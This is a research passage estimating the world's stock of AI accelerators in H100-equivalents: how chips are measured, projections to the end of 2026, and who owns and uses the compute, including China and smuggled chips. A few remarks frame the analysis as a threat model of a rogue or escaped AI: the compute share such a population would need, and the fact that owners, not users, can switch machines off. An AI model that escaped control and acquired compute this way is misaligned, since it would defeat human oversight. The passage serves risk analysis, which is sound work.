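Even accurate ratings do not determine how much useful work a chip will do, because performance also depends on the workload. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* compares Blackwell chips with H200s, apparently for equal spending. It estimates that the two perform about equally on many inference workloads, but that Blackwell delivers 1.5 times the performance in training and up to five times on the inference workloads that suit it best.

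The first two estimates roughly match the specifications. Epoch AI's typical prices are $37,000 for a B200 and $25,000 for an H200. Per dollar, the B200 offers about 1.7 times the operations of the H200 but only 1.1 times the bandwidth. The fivefold figure is much larger than anything in the table.

Links between chips may account for part of it. A model too large for one chip has to be spread over several, which exchange results at every step. Each H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours and each B200 1.8 terabytes, and racks connect 72 Blackwell chips this way. H100-equivalents don't account for these links. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* describes the H800 as an H100 with reduced networking and a minor loss of performance, yet Epoch AI counts it as a full H100. Chips scattered across many owners would be a more serious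 problem for a rogue AI, because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the links between H100s or B200s.

Software matters as well. Nvidia cites benchmarks from April 2026 in which running GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, cost $0.09 per million tokens on an H100 and $0.02 on a B200. That is a 4.5-fold saving, but the B200 has only about two and a half times the H100's operations per second or bandwidth. The benchmarks don't isolate the hardware, because the H100 ran the open-source vLLM and the B200 ran Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The B200 also served each user more slowly, at 55 tokens a second against 66, and slower service usually costs less.

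Software and other practical problems can also reduce a chip's performance. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C can do about 77% as many operations per second as the H100, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found that it performed only 60% as well, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At the lower figure, the roughly 600,000 910Cs made in 2025 would count as 360,000 H100-equivalents instead of 460,000.

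The H100 itself runs below its peak speed in normal use. AI 2027 assumes that training achieves 40% of the rated operations. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the count of the stock is unaffected. But dividing the operations a model theoretically requires by the chip's peak speed underestimates the hardware each copy needs.

### 8-bit and 16-bit figures

Older estimates often convert chips to H100-equivalents by their 16-bit performance. Epoch AI did this in 2024 but uses 8-bit performance in its current database. The two conventions give the same result for a chip that, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 of an H100 by its 8-bit performance (512 trillion operations per second) but 0.35 by its 16-bit performance (345 trillion). The difference is much larger for Rubin, which is 3.8 times as fast as the B300 at 8 bits but only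 1.8 times as fast at 16. A 16-bit count would give each Rubin about 4 H100-equivalents instead of 8.6.

The worst mistake is to measure the two chips at different precisions. A B200 does about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and an H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second makes a B200 seem equivalent to five H100s, twice the correct number.

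Nvidia's specifications make the H100's 8-bit and 16-bit speeds easy to confuse. The product page lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,979 trillion at 16 bits. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, these figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips calculations involving zeros, and the speeds are half as high without it. The 8-bit speed without sparsity, called the "dense" speed, is therefore 1,979 trillion, the same number the product page lists for 16 bits.

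Nvidia's published speeds for the B200 are more confusing. One datasheet lists both 72 and 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for an eight-chip server, while another Nvidia page labels the 72 as dense. Epoch AI's ratio fits the 36, after allowing for the roughly 10% higher speed of chips in racks. Taking 72 as the dense figure would make each Blackwell worth 4.5 H100s and raise Nvidia's stock from the equivalent of 11.4 million H100s to 16.5 million H100s, a bigger error than any from the price uncertainties in the sales count.

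AI 2027's forecast uses a third convention, which multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure. The forecast counts only chips that score at least 4,000, and the H20 scores 2,368, so it leaves out all 1.5 million H20s. To estimate how many copies of a model a company could run, the forecast uses memory bandwidth instead.

### Which measure to use

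8-bit operations are the best single measure for training. Memory capacity is the right measure for estimating how many copies of an AI the world's chips could hold. Memory bandwidth is usually better for estimating how many copies could write at a given speed, but operations matter more if the copies spend most of their time reading long inputs.

The footprint and the stock must use the same measure. If a copy's needs are known on all three measures, an analyst can calculate three shares and take the largest, because a population that runs short of any one resource cannot grow further. If only the number and type of chips are known, the published H100-equivalents will do for a first estimate. If memory was the limit, that estimate would be roughly a quarter to two-fifths too high for copies running on B200s, measured against Nvidia's stock of late 2025.

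## Bringing the count up to date

The stock of AI accelerators sold grew from about 6.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 20 million at the end of 2025, so chips sold in 2025 made up two-thirds of the later total. Using the 2024 figure at the end of 2025 would understate the stock almost threefold and overstate a rogue population's share by the same factor. The hypothetical population that took up 2.5% of the 2025 stock would appear to need 7%.

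Estimates are also out of date when they appear. Epoch AI published the 20 million figure on 20 May 2026, nearly five months after the date it applies to. If sales grew at the rate estimated below, the stock was close to 30 million by then. Anyone who needs a current figure has to extrapolate from the last good count, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate they choose.

### Why published growth rates differ

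Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the number of H100-equivalents sold in each quarter since 2022. On this trend, sales grew by a factor of 3.3 a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), or doubled about every seven months. Actual growth varied widely from year to year. The table sums Epoch AI's quarterly figures, except for the last quarter of 2025, where it uses Voronoi's.

| Fourth quarter | H100e sold | Growth on a year earlier | Growth for Nvidia and Google only |
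|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.09 million | | |
| 2023 | 0.53 million | 5.9× | 5.9× |
| 2024 | 1.9 million | 3.6× | 2.9× |
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 2.4× | 2.6× |

The last column is included because Epoch AI's data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024, so adding these makers looks like growth. Epoch AI expects this to have little effect on the fitted rate because it estimates that they made up less than 10% of production in early 2024. But in its own data they account for about a quarter of the H100-equivalents sold in the first quarter of that year, though the Trainium2 figures included in that share later proved too high.

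Sales growth has clearly slowed since 2023, when the H100 arrived and the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch also saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. For a projection from the end of 2025, an annual growth factor of 2.5 is a better starting point than 3.3.

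The stock grew about threefold in 2025. It grew faster than sales, which Epoch AI estimates were 2.7 times those of 2024, because the surge had left the existing stock small compared with each new year's sales. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth will gradually settle at that same rate.

Computing power from Nvidia chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019, according to an older Epoch AI series. The series' earlier start probably explains more of the difference than its omission of other chipmakers does, because growth was slow before the boom. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2022 were only 8% higher than in the second quarter.

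### More spending and better chips

Computing capacity grows because buyers spend more and because each dollar buys more. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows about 70% a year and capacity per dollar about 30%. Together these multiply capacity by about 2.2 each year (1.7 × 1.3), and on this basis Epoch AI expects capacity to grow two- to threefold a year.

The 30% is a long-run average, and the actual improvement comes in jumps. Epoch AI's chip counts and mid-range prices imply that Nvidia's customers spent about $25.7 billion on its accelerators in the third quarter of 2024 and $39.5 billion a year later, 54% more. Over the same year, the average price of one H100-equivalent fell from about $30,800 to $16,600, so each dollar bought 85% more. Together, these changes multiplied Nvidia's sales in H100-equivalents by 2.85. Most of the price improvement came from the switch to Blackwell, which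 gave buyers more than two years of normal progress at once.

Nothing similar had happened in 2026 by the summer. Nvidia had begun shipping Rubin, but according to Epoch AI it had recognised no Rubin revenue by the end of its July quarter. Until then, the main change in Nvidia's range was the move from the B200 to the B300, which costs about 16% more and has more memory but counts as the same number of H100-equivalents.

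*Trends in AI Supercomputers* splits growth differently. It reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, because each year they had 1.6 times as many chips and the chips were 1.6 times as fast. The figure for chip speed is higher than Epoch AI's 1.3 because faster chips also cost more, so combining it with growth in spending would count part of the increase twice.

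### A projection for the end of 2026

The simplest projection multiplies the 20 million by a yearly growth rate. By 1 December 2026, eleven months after the count, the stock sold would be about 38 million if it doubles each year, 55 million if it triples and 60 million if it grows 3.3 times. By 31 December these figures would be 40, 60 and 66 million.

This method treats the growth rate of sales as if it were the growth rate of the stock. A better one adds the new year's sales to the old stock:

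**new stock = old stock + (last year's sales × growth in sales)**

Makers sold about 13.1 million H100-equivalents in 2025, raising the stock from 6.9 million to 20 million. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as high, they will total about 33 million and bring the stock to 53 million. The table lists this result with four others, all calculated rather than counted.

| Assumption about sales in 2026 | Sold in 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Growth of the stock |
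|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the pace of late 2025 | 18 million | 38 million | 1.9× |
| Nvidia up 1.7×, other makers up 2.5× | 26 million | 46 million | 2.3× |
| All up 2.2× (1.7× spending, 1.3× value) | 29 million | 49 million | 2.4× |
| All up 2.5× | 33 million | 53 million | 2.6× |
| All up 3.3× | 43 million | 63 million | 3.2× |

The first row is close to a minimum, because the stock would nearly double in 2026 even if quarterly sales had stopped growing at the end of 2025. The second row allows for the gap between Blackwell and Rubin by assuming that Nvidia's sales grow only as fast as spending. The last row looks too high because it would require spending to grow about 2.5 times in a year even with a 30% improvement in value.

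About 50 million H100-equivalents seems a reasonable estimate of the stock sold by the end of 2026, with a plausible range of 45 to 60 million. Fewer would be in operation, because chips take time to start running after they are sold. If sales follow the 2.5-fold path, about 42 million would be running at the end of the year with a one-quarter delay, or about 33 million with a two-quarter delay.

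### Checking the projection against 2026 sales

A headline of 18 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. If that refers to the whole stock and to the year that ended in September, it implies about 41 million H100-equivalents that month. The 2.5-fold path gives 42 million. The agreement is reassuring about the method but is weak evidence for the total, because both figures rely on Epoch AI's chip sales data.

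Google's TPU shipments show that a single quarter can be misleading. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which was 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure for a year earlier and exactly on trend. But Epoch AI also reports that shipments had doubled since the previous quarter, as the number of chips rose by about 65% and the average chip became more powerful. The second quarter's total was therefore only about 1 million, roughly the same as at the end of 2025. Google supplied about 22% of new capacity in that quarter. If that share held, world sales would be 4.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 and 9.3 million in the third, compared with 7.1 million and 8.9 million on the smooth trend.

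Broadcom's AI chip revenue also points to strong growth, though it includes networking chips and other customers' accelerators as well as TPUs. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports $16.7 billion for the company's third quarter, 3.2 times the figure a year earlier, and a forecast of $21.7 billion for the fourth. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping the first chip for one of those other customers, OpenAI. Epoch AI's count does not yet include that chip, so its total may miss more of the market as new makers appear.

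Anyone can check the count each quarter against Nvidia's accounts. At the 2025 average of $16,600 per H100-equivalent, a 2.5-fold annual rise in H100-equivalents sold would require compute revenue of about $99 billion for July to September 2026, up from about $39.5 billion a year earlier. Every $10 billion below that would mean about 600,000 fewer H100-equivalents. The conversion works only while Blackwell makes up most of Nvidia's sales. Once Rubin revenue arrives, analysts will need a new price per H100-equivalent.

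The stock may be growing faster in the measures that matter for running models than in operations. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that memory bandwidth was growing 4.1 times a year, against 3.4 times for operations. The difference is larger in the November headline, where capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents that work through long tasks) grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit operations.

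### What could slow the growth

Each accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor and joined to it in a step called advanced packaging. In April 2025, AI 2027 predicted that memory and packaging would limit growth in chip production to about 1.65 times a year through 2027. The factories that make the processors had capacity to spare.

Memory supply seems to have kept up through 2025. By Epoch AI's counts, the accelerators Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 contained 1.7 to 2.6 times as much memory as those it sold a year earlier, depending on how many of the Hopper chips were H200s. But memory has become a larger share of the component cost of AI chips, reaching nearly two-thirds by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the $10 to $20 per gigabyte that Epoch AI considers typical, the memory in a B300 costs $2,800 to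 $5,600. Nvidia sells the chip for about $43,000, so it could absorb a large rise in memory prices. A physical shortage would be harder to deal with, because Nvidia couldn't get more memory by paying more.

A shortage of electricity would first widen the gap between chips sold and chips in operation, because companies can buy chips before they have power for them. Epoch AI's method of estimating power implies that each new H100-equivalent needs about 1.0 kilowatts if supplied by TPUv7s and 1.4 kilowatts if supplied by B300s. Adding 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 would therefore take roughly 35 to 45 gigawatts, more than the 30 gigawatts that all the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need.

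Better chips reduce the need for more power but do not remove it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record power capacity has doubled every ten. At those rates, computing per megawatt grows by about 40% a year, but each year's largest site still needs more than twice as much power as the previous year's.

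Money is the third limit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the largest US data-centre companies, has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Total AI capital spending was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. Two more years of 70% annual growth would bring it to about $2.9 trillion. Epoch AI also projected that the hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings to keep expanding.

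Investors were still willing to pay in 2026. CRN reports that Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion went to a single gigawatt for Anthropic, and at that price 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

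Forecasts for later years show slower growth. The market research firm IDC expects spending on AI infrastructure to pass $1 trillion in 2029, up from $318 billion in 2025, according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. IDC evidently counts a narrower set of costs than Epoch AI, but its growth rate is still informative. That rate is about 33% a year, less than half the recent 70%. With value improving 30% a year, sales would grow about 1.7-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

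### How AI 2027's forecast has held up

AI 2027 forecast that the world's stock of AI accelerators would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. It expected 1.65 times as many chips each year and chips that were 1.35 times better, which together give growth of roughly 2.25 times a year.

| End of year | AI 2027's forecast | Epoch AI's count, or projection from it |
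|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | about 50 million (projected) |
| 2027 | 100 million | |

The forecast's 2024 figure was an estimate of the past, and some of its difference from Epoch AI's count comes from makers and older chips that Epoch AI leaves out. The forecast for new production is a better test. The forecast for 2025 was 11 million H100-equivalents, and makers sold about 13 million. The stock started 2025 lower than the forecast assumed and ended the year higher.

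The 2026 forecast of 40 million also looks too low, because reaching it would take sales of 20 million, only slightly more than a year of sales at the late-2025 pace. The main reason seems to be AI data-centre spending, which was forecast at $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027 but reached the trillion-dollar rate about a year early.

Reaching about 100 million by the end of 2027 now requires no further growth in quarterly sales, provided that 2026 follows the 2.5-fold path. Sales in the last quarter of 2026 would be about 11 million, and four more quarters like that would bring the stock to 98 million. If sales kept growing at the slower rate implied by IDC's forecast, the stock would reach about 110 million. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has suggested that the company's AI business might double in 2027, which Fierce Network attributes to demand for custom accelerators.

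Rubin will make this comparison harder. In the forecast, each Rubin chip equals about six H100s in 16-bit operations. Nvidia's preliminary figures imply four, and Epoch AI's 8-bit measure counts it as 8.6. The world could therefore pass 100 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's database well before it has the computing power that number represents in the forecast.

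## Who owns the accelerators and who uses them

The company that owns an AI accelerator is often not the company that uses it. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys all the accelerators, the developers Crusoe and Blue Owl own some or all of the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 250,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025. Adding the accelerators Oracle owns to those OpenAI uses would count the Abilene machines twice.

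According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Microsoft rents some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers. The difference between owners and users matters if an AI escapes, because an owner can switch a machine off but a user decides what runs on it.

Epoch AI counts rented accelerators as belonging to the cloud company that supplies them, and it doesn't apply strict legal tests of ownership. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, a large data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch AI counts the whole site as xAI's. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI.

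### How analysts divide Nvidia's sales

Google kept its TPUs through 2025 and Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, so their owners are easy to identify. Nvidia's accelerators, about two-thirds of the sold stock, go to many customers, and Nvidia doesn't publish how many each customer buys.

Nvidia tells investors roughly how its data-centre revenue is split between types of customer. In the first half of 2025 it attributed about half to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. (Meta has no cloud business.) Many accelerators reach these companies through server makers such as Dell, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's figures include these indirect sales.

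Bloomberg's analysts estimated that 19% of Nvidia's total revenue came from Microsoft, 9.3% from Meta, 7.5% from Amazon and 5.6% from Google. Omdia, a market research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 accelerators in 2024, more than twice as many as any other hyperscaler. Epoch AI averaged these sources and converted the results to shares of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which made up 88% of the company's total. It estimated Microsoft's share at 21%, Meta's at 11%, and Amazon's and Google's at 8% each.

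These shares are too low to fit Nvidia's own statements. Microsoft, Amazon and Google add up to 37%, so Oracle would need another 13% for the four cloud companies to reach half. Omdia's figure for Oracle, 125,000 accelerators in 2024, points to only about 5%. Epoch AI therefore raised its 2025 estimates to about 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7 or 8% for Oracle, which brings the four companies to about 47%. Epoch AI calls this "an exercise in reconciliation", and the evidence for Oracle is the weakest.

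Capital spending provides another check, at least for companies that rely mainly on Nvidia. If Meta had bought 11% of Nvidia's data-centre products in 2025, as in 2024, the proportion of its capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen. That is unlikely in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The check works less well for Google, which also builds data centres for its TPUs, and for Amazon, which spends a lot on warehouses.

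The last step is to convert shares of revenue into shares of accelerators. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10% less for their servers than smaller cloud companies do. Hyperscalers make up about half the market, so they get 3 to 6% more accelerators per dollar than the market average. Microsoft's 21% share of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the accelerators, or 3 million of the 13.6 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

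### The owners at the end of 2025

The table shows who owns the about 20 million H100-equivalents that have been sold. The figures for Google, Meta, CoreWeave, xAI and the Chinese buyers come from Epoch AI. The author calculated those for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle by applying the shares above to Nvidia's sales and adding each company's AMD or in-house chips.

| Owner | H100e | Share of the sold stock | What it owns |
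|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 3.7 million in TPUs, 1.2 million in Nvidia chips |
| Microsoft | about 3.3 million | 16% | Mostly Nvidia, some AMD |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% | 1.8 million in Nvidia chips, 0.5 million in AMD |
| Amazon | about 2.3 million | 12% | Roughly half Nvidia, half its own chips |
| Oracle | about 1.0 million | 5% | Mostly Nvidia |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases | 1.16 million | 6% | Huawei and Nvidia |
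| Chinese buyers of smuggled chips | 0.66 million | 3% | Nvidia |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | Nvidia |
| xAI | 0.55 million | 3% | Nvidia |
| Everyone else | about 3 million | 15% | Mostly Nvidia |

Google's lead looks safe, because the 90% interval for its total runs from 4.3 million to 5.9 million. The order of Meta and Amazon is much less certain, since Meta's interval alone runs from 1.9 million to 2.8 million.

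Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April the researchers had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia accelerators from the "Other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents. If the double count included all of Oracle's accelerators, its size is also an estimate of Oracle's holdings and can be used to check the figure for Oracle.

The hyperscalers in the table own 13.9 million H100-equivalents, just under 70% of the total. Epoch AI calculates a share of 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share at "over 70%", while one of its newsletters gives "about two-thirds".

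The Oracle mistake may explain the lower figure of about two-thirds. The hyperscalers own 71% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 14.2 million, which is 68% of an inflated total of 21 million. Epoch AI also gives a figure of around 60%, but it covers only the computing power of Nvidia chips. The hyperscalers' share of all accelerators is higher because Google and Amazon also own the chips they design.

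That figure slightly understates the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The share may not keep rising, though. Nvidia said that customers other than hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter that ended in January 2026, and Epoch AI lowered its figure for the hyperscalers' part of Nvidia's revenue to 53% for that quarter.

### Neoclouds and the long tail

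A neocloud is a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. CoreWeave is the largest, and it discloses enough to estimate its stock directly. It reported 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI converted the added power into accelerators by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. That gives about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation. Epoch AI then added about 70,000 that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, bringing the total to 852,000.

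CoreWeave's accounts support the estimate. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

The owners that come after CoreWeave and xAI hold roughly a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia chips, but nobody has published a full breakdown of them. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of that quarter. Part of it is smuggled chips, which the table lists separately. Tesla, one of the few in this group to publish a figure, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents for training at the end of September 2025.

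CoreWeave has cited a third-party estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is right, those 15 companies own less than 0.85 million of the 3 million H100-equivalents in the table's last row. Most of the rest would belong to neoclouds elsewhere, to many very small ones, or to companies and institutions that aren't neoclouds. CoreWeave has an interest in looking big, so the estimate may overstate its size, but it suggests that the last part of the stock is divided among many owners with small shares.

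### What governments own

Nvidia reports that what it calls "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI describes the phrase as a marketing term without a clear definition. In practice it covers projects meant to give a country other than the United States its own AI capacity. Governments promote these projects, but the owners are usually companies, often neoclouds based in that country. Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

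If sovereign AI customers bought the same mix of chips as everyone else, their 15% share would be about 1.3 million of the 8.9 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia sold in 2025. That is a large part of what the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI did not buy. The figure does not show how many accelerators governments own, because if a French neocloud bought 50,000 accelerators with its government's encouragement, all of them would count as sovereign purchases.

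Governments own some accelerators outright. AMD designed its MI300A chip mainly for scientific computing, for example at US national laboratories, and Epoch AI counts all MI300A sales under "Other". China also has state-owned cloud companies, such as China Mobile.

The remainder in the last row of the table puts a rough upper limit on government ownership outside China. If neoclouds own more than half of the accelerators in that row, all other owners, including governments, universities, banks and carmakers, together own less than 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is about 7% of the world's stock.

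Public ownership used to be far more common. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in its list rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The list probably overstates the public share, because it covers only a small part of the world's capacity and governments have less reason than companies to keep their machines secret.

### China

Chinese companies had legally acquired about 1.16 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Chip Briefing quotes from the *New York Times*. Huawei supplied about 0.7 million of these and Nvidia about 0.4 million. Nvidia's chips are mostly the weakened models it made for the Chinese market, plus A100s sold before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. The estimate includes both private and state-owned companies, so it doesn't measure what the Chinese government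 controls.

China's total had grown nearly fivefold since the beginning of 2024, but Epoch AI finds that its share fell because the world's stock grew much faster. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main legal source of computing power in China, after the United States tightened export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip.

Smuggled accelerators could reverse that ranking. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate to Nvidia's legal sales gives about 1.06 million, compared with Huawei's 0.7 million. China's total would rise to about 1.8 million, more than a third of it smuggled. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of the total.

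None of this changes the world total. Nvidia had already sold the smuggled accelerators to someone else, so counting them in China means subtracting them from the totals of other owners, most likely server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia.

The smuggling estimate combines two calculations. One starts from alleged diversions of chips from legitimate supply chains. US indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing accelerators, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seems to have tens of thousands fewer accelerators in its data centres than it imported.

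These allegations may be false or exaggerated, and most have not been proved in court. They also leave out anyone who wasn't caught. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases represent between 10% and 80% of all diversion, with a middle value of 25%. This assumption affects the result more than any other, changing it eightfold from one end of the range to the other. After allowing for both problems, Epoch AI estimates the total at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

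The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal. Reporters have found dozens of vendors, with orders ranging from a handful of chips to several thousand. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips directly. This gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an even wider range.

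The researchers average the two, giving more weight to the diversion cases. The two results are similar, which is mildly reassuring, but both depend partly on the same press reports. Trade records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Supermicro case's ratio of dollars to computing power. This one route could account for over a quarter of the middle estimate if the missing servers all contained restricted accelerators.

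Chinese companies also rent accelerators abroad, which US rules generally allow. For example, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents them from Oracle. Ownership figures count these accelerators as Oracle's, so they understate the computing power that Chinese companies can use.

Customs records show where the accelerators are. Using these records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American figure is close to the hyperscalers' 71% only by coincidence, because the hyperscalers have data centres in other countries and other companies own many of the accelerators in the United States.

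Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 number, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Chip Briefing. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company expected its revenue from these chips to rise by at least 60%. But Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, at about half an H100. If all 1.5 million were 950s, they would add about 0.75 million H100-equivalents, or about 2% of the 33 million that would be sold worldwide in 2026 on the 2.5-fold growth path. China's share of the stock will therefore keep falling unless it imports far more chips, legally or illegally.

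### What the leading laboratories use

The owners' table has no row for OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the largest users of AI accelerators, because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five best-equipped developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025. An accelerator counts as used here if it was running and available to the developer, even if it was idle at times. The last column compares each figure with an operational stock of 16 million accelerators.

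| Developer | H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the operational stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| **Total** | **6.1 million** | | **38%** |

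Epoch AI's separate documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which makes no difference to the total at this precision.

The five developers' share depends on how quickly companies install the accelerators they buy. If the delay was two quarters, the operational stock was only 12 million. A longer delay also lowers the figures for Google's and Meta's laboratories, because Epoch AI uses the same delay to estimate how many of those companies' accelerators were running. The five developers' total then falls from 6.1 million to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the stock. They probably used less than half of the operational stock in either case.

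**OpenAI.** OpenAI is the only one of these developers to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents accelerators on contracts that last several years, so they tend to stay in its fleet. To convert the power figures into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI therefore assumed that the power added each year went to the mix of chips Nvidia had recently been selling, after allowing for the installation delay.

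The researchers divided the added power between chip models according to how much each model draws. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, and a B200 draws about 2,090. By this method, OpenAI had about one and a half Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. The average accelerator in this fleet draws about 1,710 watts and is equivalent to 1.62 H100s, so each megawatt supports about 945 H100-equivalents and 1,900 megawatts support about 1.8 million. Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million because it also includes some older A100s and allows for errors in the disclosed power.

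The main uncertainty is what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI thinks the figure covers only computing equipment, but gives a 10% chance that it includes cooling and the rest of the building. In that case OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents. On the other hand, the figure probably leaves out the capacity that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including it could raise the total by up to about 25%, to 2.2 million.

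**Anthropic.** The estimate for Anthropic starts from a less reliable source, a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic, its rival, had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that about half of that power ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per watt than Blackwells. This gives about 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt and 1.19 million in total.

Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. If the two companies had paid the same for each H100-equivalent, Anthropic would have had only about 730,000, which is below Epoch AI's interval. But Project Rainier, the Amazon data centre complex in Indiana built for Anthropic, alone had about 470,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, and probably had most of a second Trainium site in Mississippi. Its annual bill may have been small for the size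 of its December fleet because it paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips, or because it added much of its capacity late in the year.

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity serves the cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind uses 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running total, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The 35% and 57% are the least certain figures, and Epoch AI considers any DeepMind share from about a third to two-thirds of Google's total plausible.

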